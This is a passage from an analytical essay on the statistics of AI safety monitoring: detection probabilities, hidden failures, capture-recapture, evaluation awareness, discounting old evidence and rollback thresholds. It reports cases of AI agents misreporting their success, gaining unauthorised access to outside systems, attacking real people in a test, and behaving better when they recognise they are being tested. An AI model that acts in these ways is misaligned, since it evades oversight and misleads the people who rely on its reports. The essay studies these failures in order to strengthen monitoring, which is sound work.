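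Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough estimate of the frequency of core damage. *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) develops a Bayesian version of such an estimate. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) notes that precursors can improve accuracy when accidents are scarce, and uses simulations to compare several ways of doing the calculation. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy, 1996) reviews the programme and finds it useful, but calls for more care in interpreting its results. The estimate leaves out any route to core damage that is missing from the plant model.

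No AI developer has a comparable model of everything that can follow from a bad output, but a developer could build a small one for an agent with several safeguards. Suppose the permission check misses 1% of unauthorised deletions, a second AI model that monitors the agent misses 5%, and 20% of users have no backup. If these three factors are independent, one attempted deletion in 10,000 leads to a permanent loss.

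It is risky to assume that the permission check and the monitor fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against simply multiplying their reliabilities. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the permission check, one attempt in 1,000 leads to a permanent loss, ten times as many as if the two failed independently. The developer therefore needs to test the monitor on attempts that have already got past the check.

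This approach suits failures that software can stop or reverse. It would work poorly for the chatbot conversations about self-harm, because what happens after a bad reply depends on the person and on whether anyone else intervenes, which a developer cannot measure in a test environment.

### Mild failures and severe ones

A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that severity in AI agents is commonly heavy-tailed, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Average severity is then very hard to estimate from a record of incidents.

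Suppose every unauthorised deletion costs the user at least $100, and the probability of a loss greater than *x* dollars is (100/x)^1.1, which is a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails. The median loss is $188, but the mean is $1,100, and the largest 1 in 2,048 incidents account for half of the expected total loss. A developer that had recorded 1,000 incidents would have a 61% chance of having seen none that large. If the exponent were 1.5, the median would be $159 and the mean $300. Ordinary incidents would look similar in both cases, although the average loss differs by a factor of nearly four.

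The risk from nuclear precursors is also concentrated in a few events. Hunter reports that American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and that two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would miss this because it gives every precursor the same weight.

The rates of mild and severe failures can also move in opposite directions. In the vehicle fleet data in CCJ's *Lytx report*, low-severity incidents rose by 16% while severe collisions fell by 4%. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the analyst has an explicit model of severity, and the same applies to an AI model's failures. The developer should define severity classes in advance and estimate a separate rate for each. If all 28 deletions in 39 million sessions were minor, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.08 per million on the rate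 of severe deletions, the same as if there had been no minor ones.

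## What can be concluded when monitoring misses some failures?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the developer records every failure. A real monitor catches each failure only with some detection probability, d. If failures occur at rate λ and the monitor catches each one independently with probability d, the developer records incidents at rate λd. The expected number of incidents in an amount of exposure T is then λdT, and the gamma update changes in one place:

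Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + dT)

Using an imperfect monitor has the same effect as observing fewer sessions. Three million clean sessions under a monitor that catches half of all failures provide as much evidence as 1.5 million under a perfect one. If the monitor catches a fraction d of failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(dn) after n clean sessions. When d is 0.5, the bound after 3 million clean sessions doubles from one failure per million to two.

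The developer of the coding assistant started from a Gamma(2, 1) prior and recorded one unauthorised deletion in 3 million sessions. If monitoring detects half of such deletions (d = 0.5), the posterior is Gamma(3, 2.5). Its mean is 1.2 deletions per million sessions, compared with 0.75 if monitoring detects them all, and the probability that the rate exceeds one per million is 54% instead of 24%.

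Developers seldom know d this precisely. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. This uncertainty matters even if the developer's average estimate of d is right. Suppose the same developer had recorded no deletions at all in the 3 million sessions:

| Developer's belief about d | Chance that the rate exceeds 1 per million |
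|---|---|
| d is 1 | 9% |
| d is 0.5 | 29% |
| d is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability | 57% |

The average d is 0.5 in both of the last two rows. But a clean record is much more likely with a poor monitor than with a good one, so seeing one raises the probability that d is 0.1 from 50% to 89%.

If the monitor also wrongly flags harmless sessions at rate f, flags arrive at rate λd + f, and the developer has to subtract f before dividing by d. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per million sessions, d is 0.8 and f is 10 per million, which gives 10.8 flags per million. A developer who believes that f is 9 per million will estimate the failure rate as (10.8 − 9)/0.8, or 2.25 per million. Collecting more sessions will not correct this error, but having people check every flag will, as long as they can tell a real failure from a false alarm. False alarms can also help reveal a broken monitor.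 If a monitor normally produces ten per million sessions, the chance of it producing none in a million sessions is about 1 in 22,000, so a million sessions without a flag probably mean that it has stopped working.

### Failures that the monitor cannot detect

A monitor with a detection probability of 0.5 may have an even chance of catching any failure, in which case twice as much use makes up for the misses. But no amount of use makes up for them if the monitor always catches half of the kinds of failure and never catches the other half.

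Suppose a model has a 10% prior probability of a serious defect, and half of such defects cause only failures that the monitor cannot detect. The prior probabilities are 0.90 for no defect, 0.05 for a detectable one and 0.05 for an undetectable one. A long clean record practically rules out the detectable defect, but it is equally likely under the other two possibilities and cannot distinguish between them. The probability of a defect therefore approaches

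0.05 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

and never falls below it, however long the record stays clean. In general, if π is the prior probability of a defect and h is the undetectable share, the lowest probability that a clean record can reach is πh / (1 − π(1 − h)).

The next table shows how quickly the probability approaches this limit if a detectable defect would cause an average of one recorded incident per million sessions.

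| Clean sessions | No defects undetectable | 10% undetectable | 50% undetectable | 90% undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million | 3.9% | 4.6% | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| 3 million | 0.6% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 10 million | 0.0005% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

When half of the defects are undetectable, almost all of the improvement comes in the first 3 million sessions. Another billion sessions would lower the probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The developer could make more progress with a different kind of monitor or with better evidence before release. The value of h is also hard to establish, because the monitor's record contains no information about it.

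Reliability engineers similarly distinguish between evident and hidden failures. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains the difference with tyres. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open for a long time without consequences, until somebody urgently has to close it. Hidden failures are often in emergency equipment like this, so they make other failures worse.

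The coding assistant's permission check is this kind of equipment. If an update disabled it, nobody would notice until the assistant attempted an unauthorised deletion, unless the developer deliberately tested the check first. According to the essay, training a model to pass tests for deception can also make it better at deceiving, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. The developer would then record fewer incidents even as h increased.

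Some failures are hidden from the user but visible in the logs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that was updating a set of software tests. It deleted one it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who trusted that report would have no reason to complain. The research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. User complaints alone would be unlikely to reveal this kind of failure, while a search of the logs can be much more likely to detect it.

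### Testing the monitor on known failures

The most direct way to measure d is to run the monitor on cases with known answers, such as past or planted failures, as Davidson proposed for inspectors. But past failures are known only because someone found them, so they may be easier to detect than failures that nobody found. Planted failures are limited to the kinds testers could imagine.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a case of missed failures. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator, the company found a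 fourth incident in a set that the scan had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first scan missed the fourth incident because it never covered the right transcripts. The probability of detecting a failure is therefore the chance of looking in the right place multiplied by the chance of noticing the failure there, as it was for aircraft cracks. Testing a monitor only on preselected transcripts measures only the second chance.

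The wider search is much more reassuring, but it was tested on only four known incidents, all of which it found. A search with a d of only 0.47 would find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and all four occurred in tests built by the same partner, so an incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

A conclusion that no new kinds of misbehaviour have appeared can also depend on assumptions about detection. Williams and colleagues put a limit of 2.9 per 100,000 turns on new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their audit catches every kind with at least ten cases. If the audit detected only half of the individual cases, and ten detected cases were needed to identify a new kind, the limit would double to about 5.7.

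### Reviewing sessions that the monitor did not flag

Reviewers can also look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose a monitor has caught 400 failures in a million sessions, and reviewers find 4 more in a sample of 10,000 unflagged ones. This suggests about 400 misses in the full million, and a d of 400/800, or 0.5. Because 4 is a small count, the 95% interval for d runs from about 0.28 to 0.79. If the reviewers overlook some failures too, the true value is lower.

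For failures as rare as unauthorised deletions, the developer can instead sample from the sessions in which such a failure could have happened. If the assistant deletes any file at all in only one session in 1,000, and reviewers find nothing wrong in 10,000 of those sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of missed deletions of

3/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.3 per million sessions

This works only if the logs record every deletion, including those the assistant makes through its own scripts.

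### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A developer with two monitors can use the same method, called capture-recapture. Suppose monitor A finds 40 failures and monitor B finds 30, and 12 failures are on both lists. B has found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all failures, its own 30 imply a total of 100:

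40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two monitors have found 58 different failures between them, so both have missed about 42 others. A's estimated detection probability is 12/30, or 0.4. Because the overlap is small, the 95% interval for the total number of failures is wide, from roughly 65 to 130.

The formula assumes that B is equally likely to find a failure whether or not A has found it, but some failures are easier to detect than others. Suppose there are 100 failures, and each monitor catches 70% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each monitor then finds 40. They have about 25 in common, almost all easy, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 25, or 64. The estimate is too low because both monitors tend to miss the same failures, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. Another 100 failures that neither monitor could detect would raise the true total to 200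 but leave the estimate at 64.

Two monitors built on the same language model are likely to miss the same failures, so it is better to compare monitors that work differently, such as a classifier that reads the conversation and a program that compares the user's files before and after each session. Even then, the developer should usually treat the estimated total number of failures as a minimum. However, the estimate can be too high if the monitors specialise in different failures, because their detections then overlap too little.

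Any measurement of d also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models may reason less legibly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A value of d measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

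### Models that recognise tests

An audit's detection probability falls if the model recognises the test and behaves better. In one of the pre-release tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability to recognise tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

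Awareness is difficult to measure. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. A model may also consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't, so 96% is best read as an upper limit on how often Mythos 5.2 recognised that test.

For the detection probability, it also matters what the model does with this knowledge. Let d₀ be the chance that an audit would reveal a defect if the model behaved as it does with customers. Let *a* be the share of audits in which the model recognises the test, and *s* the chance that recognising it prevents the failure. Then

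d = d₀ × (1 − a × s)

With d₀ = 0.9, a = 0.96 and a 5% prior probability of a serious defect, one clean audit gives these results:

| Chance that recognition prevents the failure (s) | Detection probability (d) | Probability of a defect after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4.8% |

An audit with an awareness rate of 96% could be very informative or nearly worthless, depending on *s*. The evidence about *s* is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, an *s* of about 0.8. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%, an *s* of about 0.07. peralice describes these results, which come from a single task, as very tentative.

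By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For models like these, a test may exaggerate the failure rate, much as false alarms do.

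A developer therefore has to measure *s* for each model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has barely done so for Mythos 5.2. The company reported that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. It gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

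Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating it this way in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which examines a test where Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

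### Awareness in simulated and real use

OpenAI's deployment simulation largely avoids the problem, since GPT-5.2 took only about 5% of the replayed conversations for tests, a rate similar to that for real ones. Williams and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning included mentions of a possible alignment test in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to detect scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims.

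With *a* this small, awareness hardly lowers the detection probability *d*, even if *s* is 1, so *d* depends mainly on how good the graders are. But these figures are for GPT-5.2, and newer models may identify a conversation as a test more often. Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the high-stakes situations that testers create. To study those situations, a developer may have to use tests that the model recognises.

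Monitoring real use can catch a model that behaves well only in tests, if the monitor can detect its failures. The developer depends on audits to find failures the monitor can't detect. In the earlier example, a long clean record could not bring the probability of a serious defect below 5.3%. If an audit could find the remaining defects with probability 0.9, one clean audit would lower that figure to about 0.6%. If the model's awareness of being tested reduced the audit's detection probability to 0.21, a clean audit would lower the figure only to 4.2%.

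## What happens to old evidence when the model or its use changes?

Every estimate of a failure rate describes a particular model in a particular pattern of use, and developers keep changing both. After each change, a developer has to work out which part of the evidence it affects, because discarding the whole record every time would never leave enough data, and keeping all of it would attribute the old version's behaviour to the new one.

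### Which evidence each change weakens

| Change | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | Failure rates in every kind of use, audit results, detection probabilities measured on the old model | The usage mix, tests of safeguards outside the model |
| The model gets a new tool or wider permissions | Failure rates and severity for tasks that involve the tool, tests of the old permission checks | The record of other tasks |
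| Different people use the model, or use it for different tasks | The usage mix, and so the overall failure rate | Failure rates within each kind of use |
| Attackers find a new way around a safeguard | The failure rate under attack, earlier attack tests | The record of ordinary use |

The changes in the middle rows are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour depends strongly on its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its users' workflows. If the developer of the coding assistant lets it run scripts, the old record of file deletions no longer covers every way it can delete a file.

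Changes also tend to happen together. Users give a better model longer and harder tasks, so retraining shifts the usage mix. A new model may also attempt deletions with commands that the engineers never tested against the permission check. New attacks are the hardest change to assign a date to, because the developer's own records don't show when someone publishes one.

### A change in the usage mix

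The usage mix is the set of shares that different kinds of use have in total exposure. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, estimates it separately from the failure rate in each driving condition. If condition i has share wᵢ and failure rate λᵢ, the overall rate is

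λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

Suppose a model fails 0.1 times per million chat sessions and 10 times per million agent tasks, in which it acts through tools. When agent tasks make up 5% of use, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.595 per million

When they make up 30%, it is

0.70 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.07 per million

The overall rate has risen fivefold with no change in the model.

A large record does not prevent this error. Suppose the developer recorded 119 failures in 200 million sessions before the shift. With a weak prior, the totals alone give a narrow 90% interval of about 0.51 to 0.69 failures per million sessions, but this interval is wrong after the shift. If the developer also knows that 19 failures came from 190 million chat sessions and 100 from 10 million agent tasks, it can calculate the new rate before the shift happens, with a 90% interval of about 2.6 to 3.6 per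 million.

The overall rate can also hide an improvement. If the developer halves the failure rate of agent tasks to 5 per million while their share of use grows from 5% to 30%, the overall rate still rises from about 0.6 to 1.6 per million.

### Pooling records from a fleet

Popov's method updates the mix of driving conditions and the failure rates in separate steps. It models the mix with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about shares that add up to one. Each update adds the miles driven in each condition to that condition's parameter, whether or not there was an accident. The method models the accident probability in each condition with a Beta distribution, the counterpart of the gamma for a probability between 0 and 1. After r accidents in N miles, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + N − r).

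Because the steps are separate, they can use different data. For example, a car's mix can come from its own trips and the accident probabilities from the whole fleet.

Popov tested this on invented numbers, after failing to find public accident data with enough detail. Five cars each drive 100 miles, divided among five conditions. Car 1 drives only 7 miles in the most dangerous condition, and car 3 drives 45. Popov shows the results as curves. The same priors and counts give these mean accident rates per 1,000 miles:

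| | Before the trips | Own records only | Own mix, fleet's accident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, no accidents in the fleet | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Car 3, no accidents in the fleet | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Car 3, after two accidents of its own | 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Car 3's estimated risk rises after 100 miles without an accident, because those miles are weak evidence about how safely it drives but strong evidence that it spends much of its time in dangerous conditions. Pooling data across the fleet moderates the increase, because the fleet drove 127 accident-free miles in the worst condition, compared with car 3's 45. The fleet's average estimated risk also rises, from 2.3 to 2.5 after 500 accident-free miles, and this average overstates the risk for car 1.

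Pooling is more natural for an AI model, since every customer on the same version uses the same model, but customers still differ in their mix of tasks. With the rates above, a company that uses the model for agent tasks 90% of the time would have about 9 failures per million sessions, 15 times the original average. The developer could warn that customer or tighten its permissions without changing other customers' permissions. It could also forecast the rate in a new market from the mix it expects there, as Popov suggests for cars entering a new region. It would have only a prior for the failure rate on kinds of tasks that no existing customer performs.

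The method assumes that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others. Popov doubts this, because one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. In Popov's calculations, a correlation of 0.9 between the accident probabilities doubles the standard deviation of the overall rate. The assumption is even less reliable for an AI model, because its behavior on every task depends on the same training.

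### How finely to divide the record

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied the same idea to real images. They trained a detector on a large collection of driving scenes, then counted how many people it found in other scenes. It found 16,101 and missed 8,549, a detection rate of 65%. The rate was also 65% on clear days, but it fell to 58% on rainy nights, and in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. The overall figure looks very certain because it rests on almost 25,000 cases, but nearly all of them come from other conditions.

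Dividing the record leaves less data in each part. Suppose a model completes 3 million clean sessions, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is one per million sessions if the mix of tasks stays the same. For any one kind of task, which has only 30,000 sessions, the bound is 100 per million. A developer who expects one of these tasks to become popular has much less evidence about that task than about the overall mix.

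Sorting errors matter most for the rare kinds of use. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-day cases as foggy, the foggy estimate became too optimistic. By their formula, moving 1% of the clear-day cases would raise that estimate from 25% to about 51%, because the 42 mislabelled cases would outnumber the 22 real ones. An AI product's logs reliably record whether a session involved tools, but they are a less reliable guide to whether the user was an attacker. If a classifier puts even a small share of ordinary sessions in the "attack" category, the model will look much more resistant to attack than it is.

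When a case could belong to more than one situation, Herd and colleagues divide it among them by probability. If a scene has an 80% chance of being foggy and a 20% chance of being clear, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather.

### "Proven in use"

Separate records solve the problem of a changing mix, but a new model can change every failure rate at once. Engineers who want to rely on an older version's record often make a "proven in use" argument, in which they infer from a system's good behaviour in one situation that it will be safe in a similar one. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, such a record counts only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this requirement wasteful, since a small change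 rarely makes a system much less reliable.

The assessor estimates one extra number, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Its value depends on the change. If engineers add an independent safeguard and change nothing else, every failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, so φ can be very high. If they fix known faults, φ is limited by how often such fixes have made things worse. A better development process justifies less confidence, because it shows only that new versions tend to be better, and this one might be an exception.

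After the developer retrains the coding assistant, it could use past updates to estimate φ, the probability that the new version deletes files no more often than the old one. If 3 of the last 20 retrained versions deleted files more often than their predecessors, a φ of about 0.85 would be reasonable.

Salako and colleagues then calculate the least favourable conclusion that is consistent with the assessor's statements. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It is 90% confident, for each city, that the car causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. It wants 95% confidence that the rate in the second city is below one in 100 million. Their formulas give these requirements:

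| Clean miles in the first city | Clean miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| Company ignores the first city | 75.5 million |
| 460 million | about 17 million |
| 10 billion | about 110 million |

The old record helps a great deal up to about 460 million miles, but further clean miles in the first city weaken the case that the car is safe in the second. The company has stated nothing that rules out the car being almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second, and a very long clean record in the first gives that possibility more weight. Salako and colleagues agree that this belief seems absurd. They advise an assessor who gets such a result to look for evidence not yet included in the prior.

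Old evidence counts for less in a more recent example. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds little because it leaves the assessor's doubt about summer unresolved. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have not yet extended the method to software updates, which would be the more important case for AI.

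### Discounting the old record

Statisticians who run clinical trials face a similar problem when they want to reuse patients from an earlier trial. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, includes examples of such borrowing. One standard rule is the power prior, which *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With δ for that power and p₀ for the prior before any data,

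p(λ | old data) ∝ p₀(λ) × p(old data | λ)^δ

For a gamma prior and k₀ old incidents in T₀ of old exposure, the rule becomes

Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + δk₀, b + δT₀)

The developer then adds the new version's incidents and exposure at full weight. A δ of 1 pools the old and new records, and a δ of 0 discards the old record.

In an earlier example, the developer started from a Gamma(2, 1) prior, and the coding assistant then made 28 unauthorised deletions in 39 million sessions. Suppose the developer retrains the model and observes 3 million sessions with the new version. The next table compares two possible outcomes, 6 deletions and none.

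| Weight on the old record (δ) | Mean rate per million after 6 deletions | Chance that it exceeds 1 | Mean rate per million after no deletions | Chance that it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 12% | 0.70 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 81% | 0.61 | 9% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 95% | 0.50 | 9% |

If the old record kept its full weight, the developer would still be 88% confident of meeting a limit of one deletion per million sessions, although the new version has been deleting files at twice that rate. At a tenth of the weight, the old record counts as 2.8 deletions in 3.9 million sessions, and the new data quickly outweigh it.

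The main criticism of the rule, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, is that δ is hard to choose. Statisticians can give δ a probability distribution, but they still have to choose that distribution. A developer that frequently releases new versions can do better by finding the δ that would have best predicted failure rates after past updates. It can also use a different δ for each kind of task, with a low value for the behaviour that the retraining targeted.

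### Changes that nobody announced

Discounting works when the developer knows the date of the change. A change-point model also estimates the date. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. Each run length has its own estimate of the failure rate, based only on the data since that change. When a new count arrives, the model does three things:

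1. It multiplies the probability of each run length by how well that run's estimate predicted the new count.
2. It moves a fixed share of the total probability, the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, which starts again from the original prior.
3. It lengthens all the other runs by one step and updates their estimates.

If the failure rate jumps, the long runs predict the new counts badly and lose probability to the short ones. The old data then lose influence without anyone deciding to discard them. A developer could also raise the hazard rate on days it releases an update.

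*Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) analysed yearly counts of British coal mine explosions that killed ten or more people between 1851 and 1962. It found a fall from about three a year to about one, around the time of an 1887 safety law. The estimates for each year were very unstable when made immediately, but became stable when delayed until at least 15 more years of data were available. Data on an AI product accumulates much faster, but the trade-off is the same, because a changepoint model that reacts immediately will sometimes react to chance variation.

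Adams and MacKay also assume that the rate after a change is unrelated to the rate before it. This assumption suits a newly published attack better than a small model update, for which it is better to discount the old evidence than to discard it.

### Revising a safety case while the system runs

Some engineers think that ordinary Bayesian updating reacts too slowly to bad news. An estimate that starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every success probability as equally likely, reaches 0.9999 after 10,000 successes, and one violation then lowers it only to 0.9998. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) departs from Bayes' rule so that a violation lowers confidence at once.

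Their method attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning. For the coding assistant, a leading indicator could be the number of deletions that the permission check blocks per million sessions.

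Subjective Logic, the system they use for calculating with these indicators, divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r observations in favour and s against,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no data, uncertainty is 1. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, Beta(r + 1, s + 1) with the usual settings, so up to this point the method is Bayesian updating in another notation. Its advantage is that a reviewer can see whether low confidence comes from bad results or from having few results.

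The update rule first adds the new evidence to the old, as Bayes' rule would. Then, if there were violations, it departs from Bayes' rule by moving some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the indicator's own disbelief. This second step leaves uncertainty unchanged.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried the rule on a detector of traffic cones for a driving assistant. In tests before use, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They added some uncertainty to allow for flaws in the test data. They then checked the detector in a driving simulator, in windows of ten frames, and counted a violation whenever it missed at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. In one scene, where cones probably hid one another, belief in the detector dropped quickly and recovered slowly. Belief rose gradually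 in a stretch without violations, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night drive. The rule behaved as its designers intended in these runs, but this does not show that acting on its warnings would prevent accidents. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road would not have.

Suppose the share of belief that moves equals the indicator's disbelief. One violation in a window of ten frames gives the indicator a disbelief of 1/12. Belief in the detector would then fall from 0.956, its value after the original tests, to about 0.88. Bringing it back to 0.95 would take about 3,600 clean frames.

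### A Bayesian model that reacts quickly

The estimate responds slowly in the example of 10,000 successes because the example assumes that the success rate never changes, which Bayes' rule does not require. Suppose instead that the success rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing before each use, and that every new rate is equally likely. After 10,000 successes, the estimated chance that the next use succeeds is 0.9998. One violation cuts it to about 0.75, because a recent change is now as likely as not. If the violation was a fluke, the estimate recovers to 0.993 after ten more successes and to 0.9996 after a hundred.

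How quickly the estimate falls after a violation depends on the assumed chance of a change. If that chance were one in a million, the same violation would lower the estimate only to about 0.995. The developer also has to describe what a changed system might look like, and a poor description will produce false alarms or missed changes. After each suspected change, the statistical model excludes old evidence that may still be relevant.

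The rule that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose needs no theory of how systems change, and an auditor can follow each step. But its results are no longer Bayesian probabilities. A belief of 0.88 after a penalty does not mean that the detector finds 88% of cones, so a developer cannot compare it with a limit on the failure rate or use it to calculate expected harm. The result also depends on how the engineers group the data. In the cone example, one violation in a hundred frames would leave belief at about 0.88 with ten windows of ten frames, but at about 0.95 with a single window of a hundred.

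A developer can use both methods for different purposes. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest keeping leading and lagging indicators in separate parts of the safety case, applying penalties immediately for leading indicators and accumulating incident rates gradually. A sudden drop in a leading indicator would prompt an investigation or an early audit, but the developer would still use Bayes' rule to calculate the failure rate it compares with its limit.

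## When should the evidence trigger a rollback?

When its estimate of the failure rate rises, a developer still has to decide whether to withdraw the model. How much evidence it should wait for depends on the consequences of withdrawing the model too late or too readily.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a model either has a serious defect or does not, and p is the probability that it does. Rolling back costs C in lost service and engineering work, whether or not the defect exists. Continuing costs nothing if the model is sound and L if it is defective. The expected cost of continuing is pL, so the developer should roll back when

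pL > C, or p > C/L

If a rollback costs $2 million (C) and prevents a $50 million loss (L) when the defect is real, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. A developer who rolls back at exactly 4% will, on average, do so unnecessarily 24 times out of 25. The 25 rollbacks would cost $50 million, the same as the loss that the one necessary rollback prevents.

L includes only the future harm that a rollback would avert, because harm already done is the same under either choice. L grows with the number of users and with the time the developer would need to find and fix the defect. If L doubles and C stays the same, the threshold falls to 2%. But C often rises too, since a rollback takes the new version away from more users.

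Many models have an uncertain failure rate rather than a single defect. If every failure does about the same harm, the expected harm from continuing is the harm per failure multiplied by the planned number of sessions and the posterior mean of the rate. The spread of the posterior then doesn't affect a decision that the developer must make once and for all. The two posteriors from the first section, Gamma(3, 4) and Gamma(30, 40), both have a mean of 0.75 deletions per million sessions, so they would lead to the same choice, even though the chance of a rate above one per million is 24% under the first and 4% under the second. The spread matters if the developer can pay for an audit before deciding, or if there is a set limit on the rate.

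### The old version, partial measures and released weights

The simplest rule leaves out any harm from the older version. If that version's failures would cause a loss of M over the same period, the threshold becomes (C + M)/L. With M = 1, it rises from 4% to 6%. If the developer released the new model to fix a known fault in the old one, M might be 10, and the developer should tolerate up to a 24% chance of a defect before rolling back.

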